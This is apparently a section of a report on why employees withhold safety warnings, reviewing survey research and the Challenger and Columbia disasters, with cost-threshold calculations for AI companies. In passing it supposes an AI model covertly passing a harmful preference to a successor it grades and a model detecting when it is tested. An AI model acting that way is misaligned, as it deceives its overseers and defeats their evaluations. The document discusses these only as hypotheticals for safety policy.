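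Companies that ask for evidence may also discourage employees from writing it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, an opposing lawyer could later use the email in court. They argue that companies in safety-critical fields have an incentive not to document dangers unless the law requires it. They are discussing companies in general and don't show that AI developers give their staff such advice. Where a company does, an employee who believes she needs solid data thinks her manager expects a careful written case, but the company's lawyers would rather she didn't write one.

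## Whether unspoken beliefs, punishment or inaction keep employees quiet

A third view is that punishment and unresponsive managers explain employees' silence, and the five unspoken beliefs add little. An employee who puts nothing in writing because her company's lawyers dislike written warnings has understood her company correctly. Perhaps most employees who stay quiet are also right that speaking up would be dangerous or useless.

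### When silence is a sensible choice

Ordinary self-interest can keep someone quiet. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that raising a concern will lose her a promotion worth $20,000, and a 10% chance that it will change anything. Her expected loss is $1,000, so speaking up is worthwhile only if the change is worth at least $10,000 to her. It may be worth millions to the company and its customers, but she will receive very little of that. If her manager rarely acts on what he hears, she might put the chance of change at 1%, and the change would then have to be worth $100,000 to her. A small risk of punishment can therefore silence people who expect nothing to change.

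*I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, describes fear-based silence as a choice people make after consciously weighing the risks. It also describes a "deaf effect", in which an organization neither hears nor acts on calls for change.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, list the management habits that earlier researchers most often blame for employees' silence: being abusive or dismissive, routinely failing to act on suggestions, and treating dissent as disloyalty when deciding on promotions. In their survey of 346 employees of digital platform companies in South Korea, those who thought their organization regarded speaking up as useless or risky were more burned out and more inclined to leave. If such people do leave, a survey of current staff will miss some of those who found speaking up most futile.

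Managers may fail to act even when they mean well. According to UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, many avoid asking for ideas because they lack the authority to carry them out or have to meet short-term targets. Asking would create an expectation they could not fulfill. An employee who likes such a manager may still correctly conclude that speaking up is pointless.

A correct judgment can also turn into an unspoken belief. Shin and Kim draw on the theory of learned helplessness, which holds that people who repeatedly face events they can't control may stop trying even when they regain control. For example, an engineer whose old boss ignored six warnings learned that he didn't listen. If she then says nothing to a new boss who would have listened, she is applying that lesson where it no longer holds. To test the third view, researchers therefore have to find out how much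 silence the behavior of employees' current managers doesn't explain.

### What Detert and Edmondson tested

After the interviews at the high-technology company, Detert and Edmondson ran a survey to see whether the beliefs they had found there were common elsewhere. In their third and fourth studies, they built a questionnaire to measure the five beliefs. They checked that the beliefs were different from things psychologists already measured and helped predict silence after allowing for other known causes, including personality, attitudes and features of the workplace.

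The questionnaire passed both tests. Şahin and colleagues report that in the third study a statistical model with five separate beliefs matched people's answers closely, scoring 0.97 on an index where 1 is a perfect match. Its error measure was 0.05, where anything up to about 0.08 is acceptable. Detert and Edmondson concluded that the beliefs "significantly augment" explanations of silence. In statistics, "significantly" means that the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large.

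The beliefs apparently didn't follow managers' behavior closely, as they should have if they merely reflected it. According to Knoll and colleagues, Detert and Edmondson found that employees' memories of leaders' relevant behavior had only a small effect on their later beliefs. They also found no sign that open managers reduced silence by weakening the beliefs.

The interviews are weaker evidence against the third view than they first appear. Most of the people who thought speaking up was dangerous had never suffered for it, but they could still be right. They may have seen a colleague punished, or avoided punishment themselves by being careful.

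### Managers and beliefs in 67 Portuguese organizations

Knoll and colleagues compared managers and beliefs in the most detail. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal, in industries such as hotels, finance and health. Employees rated how open their manager was and how freely people could speak in the organization as a whole. They also said how far they agreed with ten statements expressing the five beliefs, and whether fear or resignation had kept them silent about a problem in the past six weeks. All answers were on scales from 1 to 7.

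Team membership accounted for about 23% of the variation in beliefs (an intraclass correlation, or ICC1, of 0.23), so most of the variation was between people in the same team. Teammates may have come to share beliefs by watching the same manager, but the researchers note that similar people may also join or stay in the same teams. The sample had only about two teams per organization, which makes it hard to separate a team's influence from its organization's.

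Employees with open managers believed less strongly that speaking up is improper, but the difference was modest. When a team rated its manager one point higher for openness, its members' beliefs were on average 0.21 points weaker. A one-point difference in how freely people could speak in the wider organization was associated with a change of only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. Together with facts such as sex and length of service, these two ratings explained about 4% of the variation in beliefs. Most of the variation seems to have sources other than the current manager.

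The beliefs in turn predicted silence. An employee who scored one point higher than her teammates on the belief questionnaire scored 0.55 points higher on fear-based silence and 0.43 points higher on resigned silence, after controlling for how open the team thought its manager was.

Managers also mattered a great deal, as the third view predicts. The table shows the results when Knoll and colleagues added beliefs to a calculation that already included managers.

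| | Resigned silence | Fear-based silence |
|---|---|---|
| Change in silence for each extra point of manager openness | −0.75 | −0.49 |
| The same, after allowing for beliefs | −0.69 | −0.40 |
| Variation in silence explained without beliefs | 25% | 12% |
| Variation in silence explained with beliefs | 34% | 27% |

Adding these beliefs to the analysis more than doubled the explained variation in fear-based silence, so they don't only reflect what managers were like. The effect of manager openness also hardly shrank, so most of a manager's influence on silence doesn't seem to work through these beliefs.

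A typical difference in manager openness between teams (one standard deviation, or 0.86 points) is larger than a typical difference in beliefs between teammates (0.70 points), so comparing effects point for point is slightly misleading. The typical difference in openness went with a difference of about 0.6 points in resigned silence, and the typical difference in beliefs went with about 0.3. For fear-based silence, the two effects were roughly equal, at 0.3 to 0.4 points each. The third view is therefore better at explaining why people give up than why they are afraid.

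Neither kind of silence was common. Both averaged about 2.5 on a scale where 1 means the reason for silence didn't apply at all. Average agreement with the beliefs was slightly above the midpoint. Many people evidently hold such beliefs to some degree but seldom stay silent because of them. Some may also have had nothing to report in those six weeks.

### The need-for-data belief may be different

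One detail of the Portuguese results, about how closely the five beliefs go together, matters more for AI than any of these figures. Detert and Edmondson treated the beliefs as expressions of one conviction, that speaking up to authority is risky or improper. If they were right, someone who holds one belief more strongly than her teammates should usually hold the others more strongly too. Researchers check this by calculating a loading for each belief, which measures how closely it follows what the five have in common, from near 0 (hardly at all) to near 1 (almost perfectly).

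Within teams, only three of the five beliefs had substantial loadings: that speaking up harms careers (0.61), that criticism offends whoever owns the process (0.46), and that employees should not bypass the boss (0.44). The need-for-data belief and the rule against embarrassing the boss in public did not.

The figures of 0.55 and 0.43 come from a score that combined all five beliefs, so they can't show whether employees who wanted solid data before speaking were quieter than their teammates. The link with silence might come entirely from people who feared for their careers.

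The need-for-data belief could differ in kind from the other four, because people may hold it out of rigor rather than fear, like the nurse who waited for a third fall. But between teams, all five beliefs had loadings above 0.5, so teams that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. A cautious team may therefore hold the need-for-data belief along with the other four.

Knoll and colleagues suggest that the five beliefs might be separate causes of silence rather than signs of a single conviction, since an employee doesn't need to hold all five to stay silent. If so, a low loading for the need-for-data belief doesn't show that it is harmless, but researchers would have to measure its effect separately.

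### Studies that measured the beliefs separately

Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, measured the effects separately. He collected data from 1,032 employees of an investment firm, about a third of them supervisors, and tested whether each belief predicted how much people spoke up to their leaders. Both supervisors and the employees themselves rated how often the employees spoke up.

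When supervisors rated how much employees spoke up, the rule against embarrassing the boss in public was the only one of the five beliefs that predicted the ratings by itself. The other four, including the need-for-data belief, each did so only when employees rated themselves, and in those ratings the rule about embarrassing the boss did not.

Employees who describe themselves as cautious in one part of a questionnaire may do so in another, which would create a link in their own ratings. Supervisors' ratings can also be inaccurate, because supervisors may not notice a hint or may best remember the employees who talk most. Neither rating records what anyone said, so the study leaves the effect of the need-for-data belief uncertain.

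Another of Starbuck's findings bears on the objection that researchers are used to sharing unproven ideas. He expected the beliefs to have less effect on people who were confident in their creativity, but in the supervisors' ratings, the need-for-data belief seemed to have a stronger negative effect on them. If this is true of AI researchers, having plenty of ideas wouldn't protect them from the belief that they need data first. But Starbuck tested many effects with supervisors' ratings and only two were significant, so this one may well be a fluke.

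Şahin and colleagues meant to measure all five beliefs among health workers and teachers in the Turkish city of Edirne. The first respondents complained that the questionnaire was too long and left the statements about beliefs blank, so the researchers dropped three of the beliefs, including the need-for-data belief. The final sample was 494 people.

Of the two remaining beliefs, the belief that speaking up harms careers was more strongly linked to defensive, or fear-based, silence. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this belief scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on defensive silence, compared with 0.08 for the belief that employees shouldn't embarrass the boss in public. People who held the second belief more strongly also made slightly more constructive suggestions, although the researchers had predicted fewer. A likely reason is that they take their suggestions to the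 boss in private. The belief about careers had no detectable effect on suggestions.

In one of his three studies, Glassenberg tried to strengthen or weaken participants' unspoken beliefs with cues meant to evoke anger or fear. The beliefs barely changed, which suggests that they are more than a passing mood. In another, the beliefs didn't predict whether participants said they would speak up in a hypothetical scenario, but Glassenberg decided afterwards that the scenario had measured willingness to help someone. The third study, which covered four organizations, gives clearer support for the role of unspoken beliefs. They predicted withholding even after he controlled for personality and working conditions. People who disliked conflict withheld more, and their beliefs partly accounted for this.

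None of these studies establishes that the need-for-data belief makes people withhold concerns. Starbuck measured this belief's effect separately, but on speaking up rather than silence. The results for the other beliefs don't automatically apply to this one, so the claim that it silences warnings about AI rests mainly on reasoning.

### What a questionnaire can't distinguish

Two employees may both agree that pointing out problems could lower their job evaluations, one because she absorbed the idea at school and never questioned it, the other because she saw her manager lower a colleague's evaluation for doing so last month. The questionnaire gives them the same score, although the first fits Detert and Edmondson's theory and the second fits the third view. Statistical controls for manager openness help only to the extent that they accurately measure how open the manager is.

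The questions about silence create a similar problem. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, Swedish researchers used a version that counts silence as fear-based if people say they keep quiet because of past bad experiences with speaking up. These people may have learned from real punishment. Also, someone who believes that speaking up harms careers will almost certainly agree that she keeps quiet to protect herself, so part of the strong link in Turkey may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

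Even when beliefs influence people without their noticing, most people can state the rules they follow, so a questionnaire can find out whether someone holds one. But it can't show that the rule came to mind automatically in a particular meeting, and an employee who agrees with it may have thought about it for years. Knoll and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly people respond when they have to decide on the spot whether to speak, and using other methods for slower decisions, such as whether to mention a problem in a written report.

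Their questionnaire used two statements for each belief instead of the original four. They chose the statements after a trial with 2,518 employees in Germany. Two statements are still a limited measure of something as specific as the need-for-data belief, particularly since one of them is about wanting to look good. The statements also focus on bosses. A researcher may worry more about what her colleagues will think of a half-formed idea, and the questionnaire would largely miss that.

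Most of the figures so far come from surveys that measured people's beliefs and their silence at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. People who have stayed silent for years may adopt a belief that justifies it. Burnout could also be involved. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combined 84 studies of nearly 35,000 people and found that more burned-out people withheld more and spoke up less, but burnout might be a cause of silence or a result of it.

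The wider research has similar weaknesses. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, examined 76 studies covering about 122,000 people. The studies used many different measures with no common theory, and relied heavily on one-time self-report surveys. Lainidi and colleagues also ask whether people have the same reasons for raising safety concerns as for making general suggestions. The answer matters for AI because a warning that a model might be dangerous is much closer to a safety concern than to a general suggestion.

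### Speaking up and staying silent have different causes

Some of the conflicting results make more sense if, as Sherf and colleagues argue, voice depends more on perceived influence and silence more on psychological safety. They found this pattern in the combined results of 162 papers and again when they followed employees for six months, partly to check whether cause and effect might run the other way. UNC Executive Development describes the connection between voice and silence as very weak.

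Most of the evidence that unspoken beliefs keep employees quiet comes from studies of silence. Detert and Edmondson, Knoll and colleagues, and Glassenberg in his four organizations all found that these beliefs predicted withholding. The failures to find an effect come mostly from studies of voice, such as Glassenberg's scenario and the supervisors' ratings in Starbuck's research. In one Turkish sample, the belief about careers predicted silence but not voice. Starbuck's self-ratings don't fit this pattern, but otherwise the beliefs seem to affect what people hold back more than how much they say.

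Companies may therefore be able to get more ideas without hearing what worries employees most. A manager who explains what happened to every suggestion shows staff that speaking up can achieve something, and they may well suggest more. But an employee holding back a doubt about the product's safety may also need to see that nobody suffers for raising an awkward subject.

Colleagues' expectations matter as well. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted whether its members spoke up. Evidently, people with technical training are still influenced by their group's norms. But these beliefs were about speaking up in the engineers' own groups, and they may have been accurate.

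Even a sense that speaking up is futile can come from an unspoken belief. In four studies, Zhang and Haselhuhn (2026, *Implicit theories of leadership malleability*) found that people who thought leaders' characteristics could change were more likely to speak up, apparently because they expected it to do more good. Two employees with the same manager might therefore disagree about whether he will act, and at least one of them would be wrong. The link was weaker for warnings than for suggestions, so changing this belief might do less to encourage warnings about speculative AI risks.

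### How to tell the three explanations apart

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to change one cause at a time. They could, for example, work with 160 teams at a software company. Each team would review a new system in which the researchers had planted a small irregularity, too slight to prove that anything was wrong. Afterwards, every engineer would tell the researchers in confidence whether anything had worried her, so that they could distinguish engineers who kept quiet about a worry from those who noticed nothing.

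Before the review, the researchers would randomly assign teams to receive up to three kinds of help: an anonymous way to report worries, a promise that someone will look into every report and reply within a week, and an instruction that a report needs no data, only a sentence about what might go wrong. Each of the eight possible combinations, from none to all three, would go to twenty teams. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues would compare what they had been told.

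If fear of punishment is the main cause of silence, anonymity should bring out many withheld worries. If people stay quiet mainly because they expect inaction, promising a reply should bring out more worries than anonymity does. If the need-for-data belief independently keeps people quiet, the instruction should help even in teams that already have anonymity and a guaranteed reply. It should help most among engineers who agreed in a questionnaire some weeks earlier that underdeveloped ideas are never worth presenting.

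The results would still need careful interpretation, because anonymity protects people from both punishment and the embarrassment of making a weak argument, and an instruction that no data is necessary may make managers seem more open in general. The researchers should also ask how safe people felt and how much they expected speaking up to change. An engineer may also find it easier to report an oddity in an exercise than to question a release that her whole team wants.

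An experiment like this would show what makes people speak, but not whether their fears were justified. To test that, the researchers could ask employees to predict what would happen to someone who raised a concern, then follow those who did for a year or two, recording their job evaluations, their promotions and whether anyone investigated the concern. If the predictions were about right, the third view would look much stronger. If people consistently expected worse than what happened, unspoken beliefs would be a better explanation.

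A cheaper study could follow teams through a change of manager. Knoll and colleagues recommend watching how teams respond to such events, since beliefs probably stay the same when nothing challenges them. If an open manager replaces a dismissive one and people start raising problems within weeks, they had probably judged the old manager correctly. If they are still quiet after a year in which nobody has suffered for speaking up, they may be following a rule they learned elsewhere. But they might also be waiting to see how the new manager reacts when a warning threatens a launch, which may not happen within a year.

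## Challenger and Columbia: engineers asked to prove danger

Surveys record what employees remember about speaking up, but rarely what they said or how their managers answered. There is a fuller record of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters, because official investigators questioned the people involved and published what they learned. In both cases, engineers feared a danger they couldn't demonstrate, and managers wanted more evidence than the engineers had.

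### The night before Challenger's launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments. Each ring was nearly 38 feet around and a quarter of an inch thick. The primary ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the secondary ring was a backup.

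Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned on the afternoon of January 27 that the night would be unusually cold. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). That evening Thiokol's engineers faxed charts to NASA and joined a telephone conference with managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, and at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the call from the participants' testimony.

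Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, explained how he thought cold might make them fail. Cold hardens the rubber, so sealing a gap with it is like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A hard ring takes longer to seal, and hot gas can blow past it in the meantime. By the time the primary ring failed, the backup might no longer be able to seal either.

Boisjoly's main evidence came from the January 1985 launch at 53°F. After that flight, he found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, in one case almost a third of the way around, which meant a lot of hot gas had passed the primary ring. Someone on the call objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had looked much worse.

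When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, because he had no data to do it with. He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". When they asked again for data, he had nothing beyond the charts, although he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the rings sprang back into shape.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, still recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

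### How the recommendation changed

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, challenged the reasoning. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a minimum temperature for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said that if NASA adopted it, the next launch might have to wait until April.

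The engineers were worried about one very cold morning, and a few hours earlier Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy treated their warning as a proposed rule for every launch. It is reasonable to want more evidence for such a rule than for a short delay, but nobody on the call seems to have separated the two.

Kilminster asked for five minutes for Thiokol's staff to talk privately, and they took about 30. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the black grease. Both men gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

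The managers had some supporting evidence. In tests, a ring had sealed even after engineers cut away 0.125 inches of it, more than twice the deepest erosion found in that type of joint after a flight. But these tests examined whether a damaged ring could seal, and Boisjoly feared that a cold ring might not seal in time.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody did.

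Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and they couldn't. The burden of proof had shifted from showing that a launch was safe to showing that it was dangerous, so missing evidence became a reason to go ahead instead of a reason to wait.

The engineers could hardly have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held on the morning of the disaster. Anyone who had claimed to prove that the cold would make every seal fail would have been wrong.

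Participants disagreed about whether the burden of proof had shifted. Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to make a point could do so, and that the discussion resembled many earlier ones. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment and for more data showing that temperature by itself made the problem more serious. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. If so, better data might have helped less than it seems, because the managers were also under commercial pressure.

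### Could the engineers have shown the risk?

The evidence that cold damaged the O-rings was stronger than anyone on the call realized. The participants had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which occurred at ring temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with rings at 66°F or above had some damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the results, but the pattern would still have been hard to ignore.

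The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley examined the same mistake in 1989. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo handout by Cherry, reprints part of their introduction. On the incomplete graph, the points formed a U, with the most damage on a cold flight and a warm one, so people concluded that temperature didn't matter. Cherry notes that people might have seen the trend if the warm flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

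Dalal and his colleagues estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut this to about 2%. That risk to the crew was an excellent reason to wait, even though Challenger would probably have survived on that estimate. Even a very good analysis would have shown that the launch was reckless without proving that it would fail.

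Edward Tufte, who writes about how to display data, puts much of the blame on the engineers' analysis. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, he argues that the immediate cause of the decision to launch Challenger was an inability to assess the link between cool temperatures and O-ring damage on earlier flights. He believes nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown a proper graph of damage against temperature.

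Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers couldn't have drawn that graph. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two of the earlier launches. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at all the launches, along with other information, and received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because the rings warmed and cooled more slowly than the air. At the launch where the rings were at 53°F, the air was at 64°F. Robison and colleagues add that Tufte's graph mixes air and ring temperatures, and that it scores damage in general, although the engineers were worried about gas blowing past the rings.

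The engineers also had mixed test results. Thompson had squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates apart slightly, as the joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But when Thiokol fired whole motors on the ground with the rings at 47°F to 50°F, the seals held. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers therefore argued that NASA should not fly so far outside its experience, without claiming to know that cold would cause a failure.

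Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his point about the missing temperatures is a good answer to the charge that he and his colleagues overlooked evidence they already had. It doesn't excuse NASA or Thiokol. The commission found that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link, and that neither had carried one out. Thiokol had a task force on the seals, but in October 1985 one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. By January, managers were asking Boisjoly for numbers he had spent months trying to get.

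### Columbia and the missing photographs

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. According to NASA (2011), a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. After 16 days in orbit, the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1. Hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

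Engineers saw the strike on video the day after launch, but the pictures were too blurry to show exactly where the foam had hit or what damage it had done. Many of them wanted better images, and the military had equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. According to NASA training slides, the head of the photo analysis group, two shuttle managers, and engineers at two contractors were among those who wanted more images. The two managers contacted the military themselves. The requests went through different channels, but shuttle program managers stopped them all. In their account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the investigators counted three separate requests and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

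Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, helped lead the team assessing the debris strike. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, he sent an email four days into the flight asking whether the crew had been told to inspect the left wing, and got no answer. After managers turned down a request for photographs, he wrote a message in which he called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, and warned that the damage might be gravely dangerous. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

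Rocha's explanation closely matches the belief that employees must not bypass the boss. But he had already asked for the pictures and been refused, so he may also have reasonably judged that a second attempt would fail. We can't tell from one unsent email which mattered more.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Columbia's engineers, like Challenger's, had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe. Managers wanted to know whether photographs of the damage were a mandatory requirement. The engineers could show that only by establishing how bad the damage was, and for that they needed the photographs. The Board also called the attitudes of the program's managers and engineers clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic.

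The managers' demand for proof is much harder to defend in Columbia's case than in Challenger's. Thiokol's engineers were asking NASA to postpone a launch, but Columbia's engineers wanted only a photograph of the shuttle, which would not have committed managers to any further action.

NASA had investigated worries on less evidence before. In 1988 it let a researcher study parts of the shuttle for hidden risks. As she recalls in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she chose the heat-resistant tiles, which had not yet caused a disaster, because the head of the mission-safety office and some astronauts were concerned about them.

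### Responding to an ambiguous threat

The foam strike was an ambiguous threat because it might have been disastrous or harmless. Shuttles hit by foam on earlier flights had returned safely, so managers could treat the damage as something to repair after landing. *Facing Ambiguous Threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) examines how group dynamics and NASA's culture led to the weak response.

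Edmondson and several coauthors developed the idea in a chapter of *Organization at the Limit*, a book about the disaster. They use "recovery window" to mean the time between a warning sign and the point when it's too late to act. They argue that during Columbia's recovery window, people played down the risk, specialists analyzed separate pieces of the problem, and managers waited to see what would happen. The chapter instead recommends an exploratory response, in which people treat the threat as real for the time being, even at the risk of overreacting, and try to learn quickly whether it is.

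The 2006 article similarly recommends recognizing early signals, practicing teamwork before an emergency, and encouraging experiments. One of its examples is the rapid response team, a group of hospital staff who come to a patient's bedside when a nurse thinks the patient is getting worse. In many hospitals, a nurse's worry is enough reason to call the team, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of its time.

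This advice works best when a first look takes little effort, as it does for the hospital team and would have for Columbia. An AI company's safety team can't treat every worry as a real threat, but it could spend an hour on each working out the quickest informative test.

### Did the engineers stay silent?

Challenger is mainly a case about how much evidence managers needed before they would act, and a poor example of employees keeping quiet for lack of data. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a seal failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Before the launch, he said he couldn't quantify the danger but argued against launching anyway, and his managers agreed with him for a few hours.

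People did stay silent at some points. Ebeling had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Nobody on the telephone conference objected when NASA asked for final comments. Boisjoly told the commission that he respected management's right to decide after hearing from an engineer, and he saw no point in doing anything further.

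The warning also didn't get past Mulloy's level of management. He considered the seals a matter for that level and believed it had been settled. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched had he known. That is easy to say after an accident, but he had no chance to consider the objections before the launch.

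Columbia is closer than Challenger to the problem of unspoken beliefs because of Rocha's second message, but he and others had already raised the concern several times. Neither disaster shows what happens to a worry that an employee never mentions, since investigators can hardly find one unless somebody wrote it down.

### Warnings that came to nothing

People study these two launches because astronauts died. If managers had dismissed a hundred other warnings without an accident, few people outside NASA would know. Looking only at disasters makes ignored warnings seem right and demands for evidence seem foolish.

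The Challenger inquiry describes another warning, about ice that covered much of the launch tower on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that pieces of ice might strike the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It had no experience of such conditions and couldn't predict where the ice would go. Its vice president of engineering told NASA that serious damage was unlikely but that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice wouldn't reach the orbiter, and managers went ahead with the launch.

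The commission criticized NASA for again appearing to require proof that a launch was unsafe, but it also found that the ice played no part in the accident. Two contractors had raised unquantified worries about the same cold weather within hours of each other, and only one of the dangers proved real. McDonald raised both with NASA that night, along with a third concern, that rough seas would keep the recovery ships from reaching the boosters. A manager had no obvious way to tell which of the three would matter.

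Danger is harder to prove when the failure doesn't closely follow the warning. Five more shuttle flights launched and returned after Boisjoly's July memo, so by mid-January 1986 someone might have counted five false alarms. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is no evidence that the next will be safe. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the commission's view that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. But Tufte finds it hard to reconcile the sense of inevitable disaster in later accounts with the 24 successful flights before the accident.

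An unneeded delay would have had drawbacks for NASA too, and how many such delays are worth accepting to prevent one disaster depends on the harm each would do and the odds of disaster. We can't work out that number from the two shuttle cases, because they don't include a count of the warnings that managers rightly set aside.

### What AI companies lack, and what they have

Thiokol's engineers could point to soot on real hardware, laboratory tests and a physical explanation, but the threat was still ambiguous by the definitions used here. An engineer who worries that an AI model will pass on a harmful preference when it grades its successor has only an explanation. Since managers didn't accept Boisjoly's evidence, she can expect more difficulty persuading her own.

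She also can't use his best argument. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times, so the engineers could say that this launch was outside its experience and name 53°F as the limit. Every new AI model is outside its developer's experience in some respect, so a rule against exceeding it would forbid every release. She would have to explain why this particular change is dangerous.

NASA had long expected contractors to prove they were ready to fly, which is how Lund eventually recognized that the expectation had been reversed. He said he should have noticed at the time. At a company that has never decided who must prove what before a release, employees may not notice when they are the ones asked for proof.

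AI developers can run a model through a thousand tests in an afternoon and often build a small version of a suspected problem, whereas NASA couldn't launch a shuttle a thousand times to see how often the seals failed in the cold. Some speculative concerns could therefore become testable much faster than Boisjoly's did, though this wouldn't help much with a model that can detect when it is being tested.

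## How much evidence a warning should need

Columbia's engineers wanted a photograph and Thiokol's wanted a postponed launch, but managers expected both groups to prove there was danger. The evidence a request needs should depend on how burdensome it would be to grant, and a short calculation shows how much the evidence needed can vary.

### Three thresholds for one concern

Let p be the chance that a concern is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, r the share of that loss a step would prevent, and c the cost of the step. The step is worth taking when

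p × r × L > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c ÷ (r × L).

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses a version of this rule to explain why the body raises so many false alarms. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion's attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Just above 1%, about 99 out of 100 runs are unnecessary, but it still makes sense to run every time.

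Suppose an engineer worries that one AI model will pass on a harmful preference when it grades the next. All the figures here are invented. The loss would be $400 million and the company could prevent half of it, so r × L is $200 million. A hearing, in which a few senior people spend some hours on her argument, costs $4,000 and is worth holding if the chance that she's right is above 0.002%, or one in 50,000. An investigation costs $200,000 and is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1%. Delaying the next model costs $50 million and is worthwhile if the chance is above 25%.

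If she puts the chance at 2%, she should get the hearing and the investigation, but not the delay. A company needs a different threshold for each step, because it would never listen to her if it required 25% for all three, and would hardly ever release a model if it required only 0.002%.

The calculation sets the threshold for a hearing a little too low, because a hearing by itself prevents nothing. If only one in ten real concerns that got a hearing were then investigated and fixed, the threshold would rise to 0.02%, which is still less than a thousandth of the threshold for a delay.

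### Counting both kinds of mistake

A company that requires a set amount of evidence for a warning will sometimes dismiss a real danger and sometimes act on a false one. Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between these mistakes. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with glaucoma, an eye disease. In its example, the pressure in healthy eyes ranges from 0 to 40 units and the pressure in diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 25 could come from either, so the doctor has to pick a cutoff. A lower cutoff detects more disease but alarms more healthy people, and a higher one does the reverse. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the doctor needs a better test.

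Suppose an AI company's staff have 1,000 concerns, of which 10 are real. Under a strict rule that requires solid data, the company investigates 20% of the real concerns and 2% of the false ones. Under a lenient rule that requires only a clear mechanism, it investigates 80% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. Each investigation costs $200,000 and, to keep things simple, always finds the problem if there is one.

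| Rule | Real concerns investigated | False concerns investigated | Total cost | Better than the next stricter option if each extra problem found is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | about 20 | $4.4 million | $2.2 million (compared with investigating nothing) |
| Lenient | 8 | 297 | $61 million | $9.4 million |
| Investigate everything | 10 | 990 | $200 million | $69.5 million |

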